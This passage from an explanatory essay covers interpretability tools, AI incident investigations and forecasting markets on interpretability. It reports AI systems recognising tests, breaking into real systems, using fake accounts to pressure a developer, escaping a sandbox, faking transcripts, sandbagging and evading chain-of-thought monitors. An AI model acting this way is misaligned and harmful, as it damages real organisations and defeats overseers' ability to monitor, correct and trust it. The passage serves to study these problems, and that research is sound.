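These descriptions can also help with the problem that arose with Sonnet 4.5. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer is about to retire it and that he is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one run Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one description of its activity read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

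To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random points from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each. A language model then flagged a transcript if it judged that at least one description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model 97% of the time.

The method flags a transcript if the judge flags even one of its 50 descriptions, so a judge that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The researchers therefore ran the method on real use for comparison, using 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff coding with Claude. It flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

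On 10 of 16 evaluations, it flagged more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The model wrote this in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, the blackmail test.

Nobody can check these figures against what the model really believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to make it more or less suspicious. Steering it towards or away from the idea of a test moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

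This is good evidence that the tool detects something related to suspicion, but it does not give the true rate. On the blackmail test, the tool flagged fewer transcripts than someone reading the model's words would, because checking 50 points in a response of several thousand words can easily miss the relevant passage.

### Invented details

The main objection to natural language autoencoders is that the network writing the descriptions can plausibly describe something that the model's activity does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false statements about the model's input text, and further training did not reduce it. For instance, when the input was a passage about Korean dynastic records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

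Broad themes and recurring statements were right more often than names, quotations and one-off statements. The researchers also deleted single statements and measured how much worse the second network then reconstructed the activity. Deleting true statements worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to verify any particular statement.

These checks work only for statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. A statement such as "the model wants to mislead the grader" can't be checked this way, and the tool may invent such statements more or less often than it invents statements about the text. Anthropic's training method is another reason for caution. The describing network first learned from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about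 at a given point in a text, so it may have learned what such thoughts usually sound like.

Another worry is that the two networks might develop a private code, making the readable meaning of the descriptions irrelevant. The researchers found little sign of this. Rewording or reordering the descriptions, or translating them into French, made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

Even a perfectly accurate tool of this kind would not explain how the model computes anything. It would not show which part of the activity led to a description, or how activity in one layer produces activity in the next. Its success therefore can't show that full reverse engineering is possible.

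The tool also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each piece of activity it describes, so describing a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens, which the researchers consider roughly the practical limit. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Investigators have to choose which passages to examine, whereas a probe can run on everything.

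### The global workspace paper

In July 2026 Anthropic published a paper on the Jacobian lens, another way of reading a model's activity as words. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens identifies the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it writes them.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. If h is the activity in one layer and y is the later activity from which the model chooses its words, the Jacobian J = ∂y/∂h records how much each part of y would change after a small change in each part of h. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts,

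J̄ = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N)/N,

and then computes J̄h for new activity and translates the result into words. Suppose that raising a certain signal by 1 raises the score of the word "Paris" by 2 in one text and by 4 in another. The average is 3, so when the signal has a strength of 0.5, the lens adds 1.5 to its reading for "Paris".

The paper compares the concepts found in this way to a "global workspace", an idea from neuroscience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains for general readers that people can describe and deliberately use only some of what happens in their brains, while the rest, such as adjusting their posture, goes unnoticed. Anthropic's researchers argue that a language model likewise has a small set of representations it can report and use for flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing.

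In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the finding in terms of the neuroscientific theory they helped develop. They exchanged questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the paper reporting the finding was still being revised, and it changed partly in response. Their involvement subjected the work to expert criticism before publication, but it was not an independent replication of the experiments. The lens's use as a safety tool does not depend on whether Claude is conscious.

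It matters more for safety that the lens leaves out most of a model's processing. The lens is built to find what the model is ready to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own tool. A model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, might be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods that examine its internals could detect it. A tool that translates activity into words might miss dangerous reasoning that took this form. Nobody yet knows how common this is.

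Some of the lens's errors came from the method, and researchers have since reduced them. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that some positions in the texts gave very noisy sensitivities that corrupted the average. For example, if nine positions gave a sensitivity of 1 and one noisy position gave 41, the average would be 5. An improved version sorts activity into groups, computes a separate table for each and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It was better at recovering the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, although Anthropic describes the result as preliminary.

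### Investigating real incidents

AI models caused several real security incidents in 2026, and developers had to explain why. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has recently put a great deal of work into them.

Four of the incidents involved Claude models that gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened during security tests from the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. It therefore matters whether the model believed its targets were real, because attacking a target it believes is simulated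 is a different kind of error from continuing after it realises the target is real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is hard to establish from a transcript, which may show a model arguing that a target is only simulated, but not whether that argument led to the decision or excused it afterwards. Evidence from the model's internals could help distinguish these cases, provided that the interpretability tool does not produce false evidence of a motive.

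Anthropic found the incidents by searching text. An early search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four because it left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A tool that writes hundreds of tokens for each piece of activity could not work on that scale.

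A separate incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking challenge. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

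XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI tested them, but that the two organisations disagree about why. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could better recognition of tests, and good behaviour looks the same in both cases. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 addressed this problem, which has become more pressing now that models have done real damage.

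Another investigation used no evidence from the models' internals. In July 2026 AI agents running a security benchmark at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page account contains the word "activation" or "interpretability".

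METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained successful small-scale fakery. Henry concludes that the model seemed unreadable only because nobody had read its internals. That is partly fair, but METR could not even query the main model, and Henry accepts that tools for studying such long episodes are still young. OpenAI says its existing chain-of-thought monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running, so ordinary monitoring might have been enough to prevent this incident. Internal evidence would have been more useful afterwards, when investigators could not fully trust the transcripts.

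### The cases that reach the public

Most of the successes described here come from Anthropic, which built the models, applied its own tools to them and decided what to publish. That does not make the findings false, but it makes the number of successes hard to interpret. A reader who sees only five successful case studies cannot tell whether a tool gave a useful lead in five of ten investigations or five of 100.

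Anthropic could correct for this by recording every investigation in which its staff tried an internal tool, what they believed beforehand and whether the tool changed their minds. Karvonen and colleagues came closer to this in their test on natural behaviour, because they chose the questions without knowing which the tools could answer. The published cases show that internal tools sometimes help, but that test's null result is a reason to doubt that they usually do.

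### Why demand is rising

Reading the chain of thought was enough in the Gemini case because the model wrote down what was driving its decision. Laboratories now have evidence that newer models do this less reliably. AISI defines monitorability as how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

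This can happen when a model no longer needs to write down its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into its chain of thought. A monitor that reads only the text then sees less of the reasoning, even if the model isn't hiding anything.

Another is that a model gains control over what it writes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a news site, gives OpenAI's figures for this control as 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. These figures measure how well a model can control its written reasoning, not how often a monitor misses something, so they don't show how much harder Astra is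 to monitor.

OpenAI also tested the monitors directly by instructing Astra to evade them. The model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

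These results come mostly from tests in which the researchers told the model to hide. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a fall in flags is harder to interpret when models are harder to monitor. Suppose a monitor used to flag 2% of tasks and now flags 1%. If it caught 80% of misbehaviour before and catches only 40% now, the true rate is still 2.5%.

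Anthropic faces the same difficulty. Its system card for Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, reports that monitoring found no long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight. The card also ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling the contents of its written thinking.

OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. This makes interpretability more valuable if it works, but no more likely to work. It also leaves less time, because developers would need a dependable way to examine a model's internals before its chain of thought stops being a useful guide.

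## How past forecasts turned out

Since at least 2023, people have published forecasts of whether a dependable interpretability method will arrive in time. Few have come due. Many of the forecasts are prices on Manifold, where users bet play money on questions that other users write. A price of 30 units for a share that pays 100 if the answer is yes implies a probability of roughly 30%. The person who wrote the question usually also decides the answer.

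### Ten predictions about one paper

On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, a researcher who had long argued that interpretability tools should be judged by how useful they are on practical tasks, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. The paper came out later that month and applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen...* reproduces all ten predictions. Casper expected the first three because researchers had achieved similar results before. The other seven would have been new, and for most he wanted SAEs to do at least as well as simpler techniques.

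| What the paper would do | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap | Outcome minus probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have people look at what activates a feature and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 | +0.01 |
| Turn hand-picked features up or down and observe the effect | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 | +0.05 |
| Give a hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 | +0.20 |
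| Adapt a model by training through its SAE, and beat standard low-cost methods | 20% | No | 0.0400 | −0.20 |
| Show that a model running through its SAE loses abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No | 0.0400 | −0.20 |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 | −0.25 |
| Find and fix a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 | −0.05 |
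| Detect unusual events, such as jailbreaks, by their high reconstruction error | 15% | No | 0.0225 | −0.15 |
| Make a model more robust by disturbing its SAE features during training | 10% | No | 0.0100 | −0.10 |
| Make arbitrary edits to a model, not ones chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No | 0.0025 | −0.05 |
| **Total** | **3.74 expected** | **3** | **0.2226** | **−0.74** |

The yes and no answers are Casper's own. His Brier score is the mean of the squared gaps:

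Brier score = 0.2226 / 10 ≈ 0.022.

Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Casper also did better than the score of about 0.10 that his own probabilities implied for these ten predictions. That figure is the average of p(1 − p), the expected squared gap between forecast and outcome when a probability p is exactly right.

Casper nevertheless wrote that the paper had underperformed his expectations. The two judgements are compatible because the Brier score ignores the direction of an error, which the last column shows. The three easy predictions added 0.26 to that column's total, and the seven harder ones subtracted 1.00. Casper expected about one of the seven harder achievements, without knowing which, and none happened. Forecasters who give hard achievements low probabilities will get very good Brier scores if the field keeps failing to reach them.

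The shortfall is small, though. If the predictions were independent, Casper's own figures implied about a one-in-three chance that none of the seven would happen, so the result was not very surprising. He took the paper as a reason to worry that Anthropic was presenting its interpretability research as safety work without showing that it was useful. The shortfall alone is weak support for this worry, but he had other grounds, such as the lack of comparisons with simpler methods.

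The sign of the total also depends on a single grading decision. Casper counted Anthropic's experiments with safety-relevant features as an example of a useful type of task, but not as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, because Anthropic had not shown that the method could compete with others. A more generous judge who counted them as both would have given the paper a total of +0.26, meaning it had beaten expectations. The Brier score would still have been good, at 0.072. One reader argued that the paper's steering examples were a practical task. Casper replied that a fair test would start from a list of edits fixed in advance and compare SAEs with other ways of making them.

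Another reader thought Casper had undervalued the paper's main result, that SAEs could find interpretable features in a large commercial model at all. Earlier work had used much smaller models, and outside researchers could not run the experiment themselves. None of the ten predictions was specifically about whether the method would scale.

### What the next paper would contain

Later in 2024 Casper made eight new predictions, this time about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The probabilities added up to 165%, so he expected the paper to achieve one or two of the eight. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that the total should be well below 100%, because the team would probably publish a good result on any one of them by itself, and its next paper might just as easily be about something else or report a failure. The team member said the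 forecast depended on how a laboratory divides its work into papers, and that Casper should have used fixed dates. Casper partly conceded the point and promised not to complain much about a paper that did only one of the eight things but did it really well.

He also explained that he was predicting what would happen, not what was possible, and that he thought almost all of the eight could well be possible. His low numbers are therefore not evidence that he believed in an intrinsic limit.

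Nanda set up a prediction market on whether anyone would, within a year, use SAEs or a similar method to beat simpler techniques on a practical task. Traders put the chance at 63%, which Casper called surprisingly low despite his criticism of the field. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues, including Nanda, reported that SAEs had lost to a linear probe at detecting harmful requests. That result counted against a yes but could not settle the market, because a success by any other group would have been enough.

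### Markets that have closed

A Manifold user turned Casper's original list into a market on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of its ten items within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. At one point traders gave this a 16% chance. The market resolved no in June 2025.

With the three easy items done, a yes required five of the seven harder ones. If the seven were independent, a 16% chance of that would imply about a 45% chance for each, far above the 5–25% that Casper had given for a single paper. A year of work by the whole field should produce more than one paper does, but only 15 people had traded at that point, so the price may reflect little more than a few hunches. The outcome is not very informative either, because the answer would have been no whether researchers had achieved three items or seven. The market's creator also presumed that they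 had fallen short of eight and invited anyone who disagreed to make the case.

Another market used a list of 200 concrete open problems that Nanda proposed in December 2022. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) resolved at 14%. The creator counted 29 solved problems at the end of 2024, up from 12 in July 2023, or about one more a month.

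Although the title refers to solved problems, the rules counted a problem if the online list recorded any existing work on it. The share of problems solved was therefore probably below 14%, while the share people had worked on may have been higher, because the count misses any work that nobody added to the list. Nanda's list was a set of research questions, not a forecast, so the low figure does not show that the field failed to meet a prediction.

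In a larger Manifold market, *Will OpenAI release weights to a model designed to be easily interpretable...*, 84 traders bet on whether OpenAI would share such a model with an outside safety organisation by the end of 2024. The market resolved no after a user asked moderators to step in because the creator had deleted their account.

A trader had said that a yes would require someone to find a way to make a model easier to interpret, and OpenAI to invest heavily in it and be comfortable releasing the result. Failing any of these conditions could lead to a no, so commercial caution could produce one whether or not networks are understandable. The rules also required the model to keep up with language models no more than two years older. OpenAI published its sparse models the following year, but they are so inefficient that they would have struggled to meet that condition even with a later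 deadline.

In Manifold's *Will researchers extract a novel program from the weights of an LLM...*, thirteen people traded on whether, by the end of 2025, anyone would have a technique for translating an algorithm from the weights of a model with more than 50 billion parameters into an ordinary programming language. Copying every weight into a long Python program would not count. A clear answer would have been useful because such a translation is close to what full reverse engineering would make possible. In mid-2026, the market-tracking site Accrue still listed the market as closed at 23% and unresolved on its page about the question's creator, *Nevin Wetherill*.

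### A pattern unknown in 2006

*By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful...* is by far the most active of these markets and closes at the end of 2026. Its judge is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Under his demanding condition, someone must find a pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been new to AI and cognitive science in 2006.

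He would not count, for example, an experiment in which researchers found where a model called GPT-J stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France, and changed the model so that it placed the tower in Rome. That was a real finding about GPT-J, but programmers could write such facts into software long before 2006. Yudkowsky also excludes familiar statistical methods, even if a model turns out to have invented them independently. He wants to know how language models do what older AI could not, and expects that nobody will have any inkling of this by the deadline.

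The price on Yudkowsky's question was 30% when 781 people had traded on it, 26% at 789 traders and 11% at 802. A price can fall like this without any bad news. Suppose a discovery has a 30% chance of happening over two years and is equally likely at any time. If nothing has happened after one year, the chance for the remaining year is about 16%, and with three months left it is about 4%. The decline is mostly evidence that traders have not seen a discovery they expect Yudkowsky to accept.

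Traders are betting on whether Yudkowsky will accept a result, because the question resolves by his personal judgement. He sold his own shares to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Traders have found the condition hard to apply. One asked for a behaviour that would qualify if researchers fully understood it. Yudkowsky answered "Being able to talk like a person", and the trader, who was looking for a research project, asked for something narrower. Others proposed published results, including a paper that described an apparently new optimization method learned by small transformers and another that showed how language models track which attribute belongs to which person. A trader replied to the second that older AI programs could already do that by writing lives(Alice, Paris).

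The biggest bettor on yes argued that hardly anyone except Olah's team had tried this kind of research until recently, and that the simplest ideas, such as using autoencoders to find features, tended to work immediately. That was too optimistic about sparse autoencoders, at least for practical uses. But the bettor also argued, reasonably, that if researchers came to understand language models completely and the answer was still no, the problem would probably be the requirement that a pattern be "not known in 2006". Even if researchers traced thousands of circuits and reliably caught deceptive models, the answer at the end of the year could still be no, because they might not have found anything that a cognitive scientist of 2006 would have called new.

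### Dates still to come

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His forecast was for a later date. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. Missing the 2027 goal would not prove this forecast wrong.

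In the same essay, Amodei thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Together, his dates imply that interpretability could be ready three to nine years too late. He drew that conclusion himself and used it to argue for more research and for export controls on chips, which he thought could provide an extra year or two.

Nobody has said what share of problems counts as "most", or how often a tool must succeed to be reliable. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, AI agents with interpretability tools found the planted behaviour less than half the time even on the easiest models, which would miss the goal however those terms were defined. But those were open models with artificial faults, and Anthropic may have better tools for its own models. The company could reasonably declare the goal met or missed on the same evidence,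 depending on which problems it counted.

Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, made the boldest claim. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the host asked him when researchers would confidently understand a network's features, circuits and weights. Ho replied that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out" and told his hosts to hold him to it.

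Ho's forecast will be hard to judge, because he also said that the answer might not take the form of features and circuits and might need a new idea of a model's basic units. Earlier in the interview he suggested measuring progress as the share of a network that researchers can explain by reconstructing its activity. Google DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on similar measures and later regretted it. Researchers could therefore reconstruct almost all of a network's activity in 2028 without settling whether Ho was right.

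Gao's December 2025 essay is more cautious and even harder to score. Gao expects much more progress in the next few years but sets no date for a fully interpretable model of any size.

Someone has also set up a market on whether researchers will solve ambitious interpretability by 2028, to learn whether people think the programme is a good research direction. One participant asked what would happen if AI did the work, since almost every way they could imagine the market resolving yes relied heavily on AI assistance. The creator would count work by AI assistants, but not a solution found by an AI that had already taken control from humans. The price therefore partly reflects how soon traders expect AI to automate research. Another participant doubted that anyone would have a fully understandable model by 2028 but still expected the ideas developed along the way to be useful, in which case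 a low price would not be an argument against the research.

Manifold's *By 2028 will we be able to identify distinct submodules/algorithms within LLMs?* has more concrete terms. Researchers must identify at least ten parts of a large model that each do an understandable task, such as addition or sorting, or identify one and prove there are no others. They must also show that the model uses them. For instance, if a part sorts lists, changing it to sort backwards should make the model give its answers in reverse order.

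A trader still objected that many neurons might each contribute a little to a task, so that a small set would fail at it and a set large enough to succeed would include most of the network. The creator said that the question would then most likely resolve no, depending on how tangled the parts were. Arora and colleagues' Dallas circuit could be a close call, because they could change the model's answer, as the question requires, but had interpreted only a small part of the circuit.

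Two other open questions are about money. A 2024 copy of Manifold's *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE features as interpretable?* lists a related market that gave a 57% chance that someone will spend more than $30 million by the end of 2027 on a model intentionally trained to be easier to interpret. In Manifold's *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get...*, 16 traders gave a 30% chance that some company will earn at least $100 million from mechanistic interpretability in 2028. Both could resolve yes without any new understanding if customers and investors are enthusiastic enough.

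| Who and when | Claim | Probability or date | Outcome or state by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper, May 2024 | Ten things Anthropic's next SAE paper might do | 5% to 99% | Three happened; Brier score 0.022 |
| Manifold traders, 2024–25 | At least eight of those ten achieved within a year | 16% at one point | No |
| Nanda's market, 2024 | SAEs or a similar method beat simpler ones on a practical task | 63%, within a year | A test by Nanda's own team went against SAEs |
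| Manifold traders, from July 2023 | Share of 200 open problems with existing work | End of 2024 | 14% |
| Manifold traders, from 2023 | OpenAI shares a model designed to be interpretable | End of 2024 | No |
| Accrue, price at closing | A new program extracted from a large model's weights | 23%, end of 2025 | Still without an answer in mid-2026 |
| Yudkowsky's market | A pattern unknown in 2006 found in a language model | 11%, end of 2026 | Open |
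| Amodei, 2025 | Anthropic's goal: reliable detection of most model problems | 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, 2025 | Reliable diagnosis of even very advanced AI | 2030–2035, a "strong" bet | Open |
| Ho on Sequoia Capital's podcast, 2025 | Researchers "figure it all out" | 2028 | Open |
| Gao, December 2025 | Much more progress on full understanding | Next few years | Too vague to score |
| Market on ambitious interpretability | Someone solves it | 2028 | Open |
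| Manifold traders | Ten understandable parts found in a large model | 2028 | Open |
| Manifold traders, 2024 | A model costing over $30 million trained to be easier to interpret | 57%, end of 2027 | Open |
| Manifold traders | A company earns at least $100 million from mechanistic interpretability | 30%, in 2028 | Open; creator plans to decide in January 2030 |

### Prices that do not mean what they seem to

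A badly written question can make a market price look informative when it isn't. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* resolves yes once the research community broadly agrees that it fully understands the model, and stays open until then, with no deadline. The rules allow no partial answers, so the market's price of 33% didn't mean that researchers understood a third of GPT-2, though a reader might take it that way.

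As a commenter pointed out, this means the market can never resolve no. Someone certain that researchers would eventually succeed might still pay only 33 units for a share worth 100, because the money would be tied up until then. That would be a fair price for a payout in about 23 years if they wanted a return of 5% a year, or in under 12 years if they wanted 10%. The price therefore reflects traders' impatience as well as their beliefs about GPT-2, and only eight people had traded.

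Even a good question can draw too few traders to produce a useful forecast. A researcher who worked on SAEs asked on Manifold whether Anthropic's new way of training them gave features as interpretable as a rival method's, and pointed to a published procedure for measuring this. Two people traded, and the price was 50%, as one would expect if nobody knew anything. The researcher warned that clear results would take many samples, so the answer depended on whether anyone would bother to run the test.

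### Who decides, and who benefits

Many of these forecasts have a judge with a stake in the result. Casper graded his own predictions, Yudkowsky will rule on a question he wrote to express his own view, and the creator of the revenue market will resolve it using a personal estimate. But Casper and Yudkowsky were open about this, and Casper published enough detail for others to regrade his list. Amodei and Ho run companies that gain if customers and investors believe interpretability will work, and Anthropic has invested in Goodfire. That gives both a reason to sound confident, though they may have founded or joined such companies because they already believed it would work.

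Commercial interest has also led people to announce success too early. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British Parliament that "recent advancements" had resolved the black-box problem. Nanda replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false.

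Sceptics have mostly avoided forecasts that could be proved wrong by a set date. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* opened by calling current work very far from useful, but conceded that a new field could become useful as its methods slowly grew more powerful. That position is sensible, but neither a success nor a failure in the following year would have been strong evidence against it.

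### Surprises that nobody asked about

Apart from Casper's three repeats of earlier work, every yes-or-no question here with a known answer came out no, so someone who always predicted nothing new by the deadline would have been right every time so far. This gives some support to scepticism about short deadlines, but not to the idea of an intrinsic limit, because slow progress on a soluble problem would have left the same record.

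The questions also reflect what their writers saw as the main obstacle, and views on that have changed quickly. In July 2024 Olah wrote in Anthropic's monthly update that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem. By then he had moved on to "the next five hurdles". In 2025 Ho still listed the resolution of superposition, which he considered mostly complete, among the field's key achievements. In October 2026 Cammarata, Ho's colleague at Goodfire, argued that many neurons had never needed untangling.

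In 2024, forecasters could bet on several questions about SAEs. But none of the questions that have resolved covered two of the larger advances of the next two years: the findings that a model's own neurons are a good basis for circuits, and that one language model can learn to describe another's activity in plain English. The forecasting record therefore makes the optimists look worse than the research itself does.

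## Which future results should change each side's mind

The forecasting questions resolved so far do little to show which side is right. More useful questions would have answers that depend on this, and the two sides would have to agree beforehand what each answer means. Otherwise optimists can call any failure a delay, and sceptics can dismiss any success as too small to matter.

### How far a result should move a belief

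Suppose researchers agree on a milestone for full reverse engineering and set a date for it. They give it a 40% chance if the limits are methodological and a 5% chance if they are intrinsic. The likelihood ratio of success is then 0.40/0.05 = 8, and the rule for updating a belief is

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the limits are methodological has odds of 1 to 1. Success raises these to 8 to 1, or 89%. A sceptic who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which success raises to 8 to 9, or 47%. Failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, so it lowers the two probabilities only to 39% and 7%.

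Failure is weaker evidence than success here because it was the more likely outcome on both hypotheses. Even if better methods could solve the problem, researchers had a 60% chance of missing the date. A sceptic who wants failure to be stronger evidence should therefore ask optimists for a milestone they consider almost certain. If they gave it a 90% chance, failure would lower a 50% belief that better methods could solve the problem to about 10%.

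A missed milestone is weak evidence if probably nobody tried to reach it. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that anyone will fund an attempt at the original milestone. Its chances of success fall to 4% and 0.5%, and a failure lowers a 50% belief only to 49%. Someone who knows that nobody tried should not change their mind at all. This is a problem for forecasts about full reverse engineering, because large laboratories have been moving away from it. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Question writers can make a question conditional, so that it counts only if teams spend at least a stated amount of money or labour on the attempt.

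How much a result should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than the other, not on how impressive it is. If an interpretability tool exposed a dangerous plan in a frontier model just before its release, that would be important news. But partial understanding might be enough to make that discovery, even if full understanding is impossible. If the chance of the discovery is 60% when full understanding is possible and 50% when it is not, making it raises a 50% belief that full understanding is possible to only about 55%.

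Even people who agree on the likelihoods usually need several milestones to resolve a disagreement. The two people in the example start 40 percentage points apart, and one result leaves them 42 points apart if it is a success or 32 if it is a failure. A second, independent success with the same likelihood ratio would bring them to 98% and 88%.

### How forecasters look for good questions

One way to find such milestones is adversarial collaboration. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes this as scientists on opposing sides designing decisive tests together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried it in April and May 2023 on the question of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

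*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on an eight-week project with 11 people sceptical of the risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with very good forecasting records, and everyone in the concerned group was an expert in the field. The participants read background material, talked online and by video, and looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by about 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

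The researchers rated each question in two ways. A question's value of information is how much a person expects the answer to change their own belief. If this means the average size of the change in percentage points, the milestone in the example above scores 17.5 for the person at 50% and 6.3 for the sceptic. A question's value of discrimination is how much the answer should narrow or widen the gap between two people's beliefs.

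The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why the gap stayed so wide.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The report gives a reason to expect such small effects. People's present beliefs take into account the answers they expect, so if one question could be relied on to close most of a gap, they would already disagree less.

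The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about AI alignment, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Interpretability researchers similarly disagree about how to measure progress. A much better score on Gao's tests of explanations might not change the minds of Google DeepMind's team, and a successful audit might do little to persuade Gao that anyone understands the model. Both sides could sensibly use the team's own test of a good proxy task, which is whether success would make you "actually update toward believing you'd made progress".

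Interviews are another way to find questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each person named events that would significantly change their estimate and that they considered at least 10% likely. Some of these likelihoods were conditional on an earlier event, which links the events into a tree. The researchers turned the interview responses into 75 precisely worded questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how the answer to each would affect their beliefs.

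Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. But the best question in the comparison, about an AI disaster with many deaths and an ineffective response, had only 6.3% of the value of learning the final answer. A popular question about whether OpenAI's "superalignment" project would succeed had 0.28%. These ratings come from only eight people, all fairly sceptical about the risk, and the process took a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview, which a small field like interpretability could manage.

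Opponents may also divide the problem differently. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests using another person's breakdown of a problem with one's own probabilities. A critic of Gao's plan, for example, might give an interpretable GPT-1 a 50% chance and the step from there to GPT-2 only 5%. The main dispute would then be about whether lessons from small models apply to larger ones.

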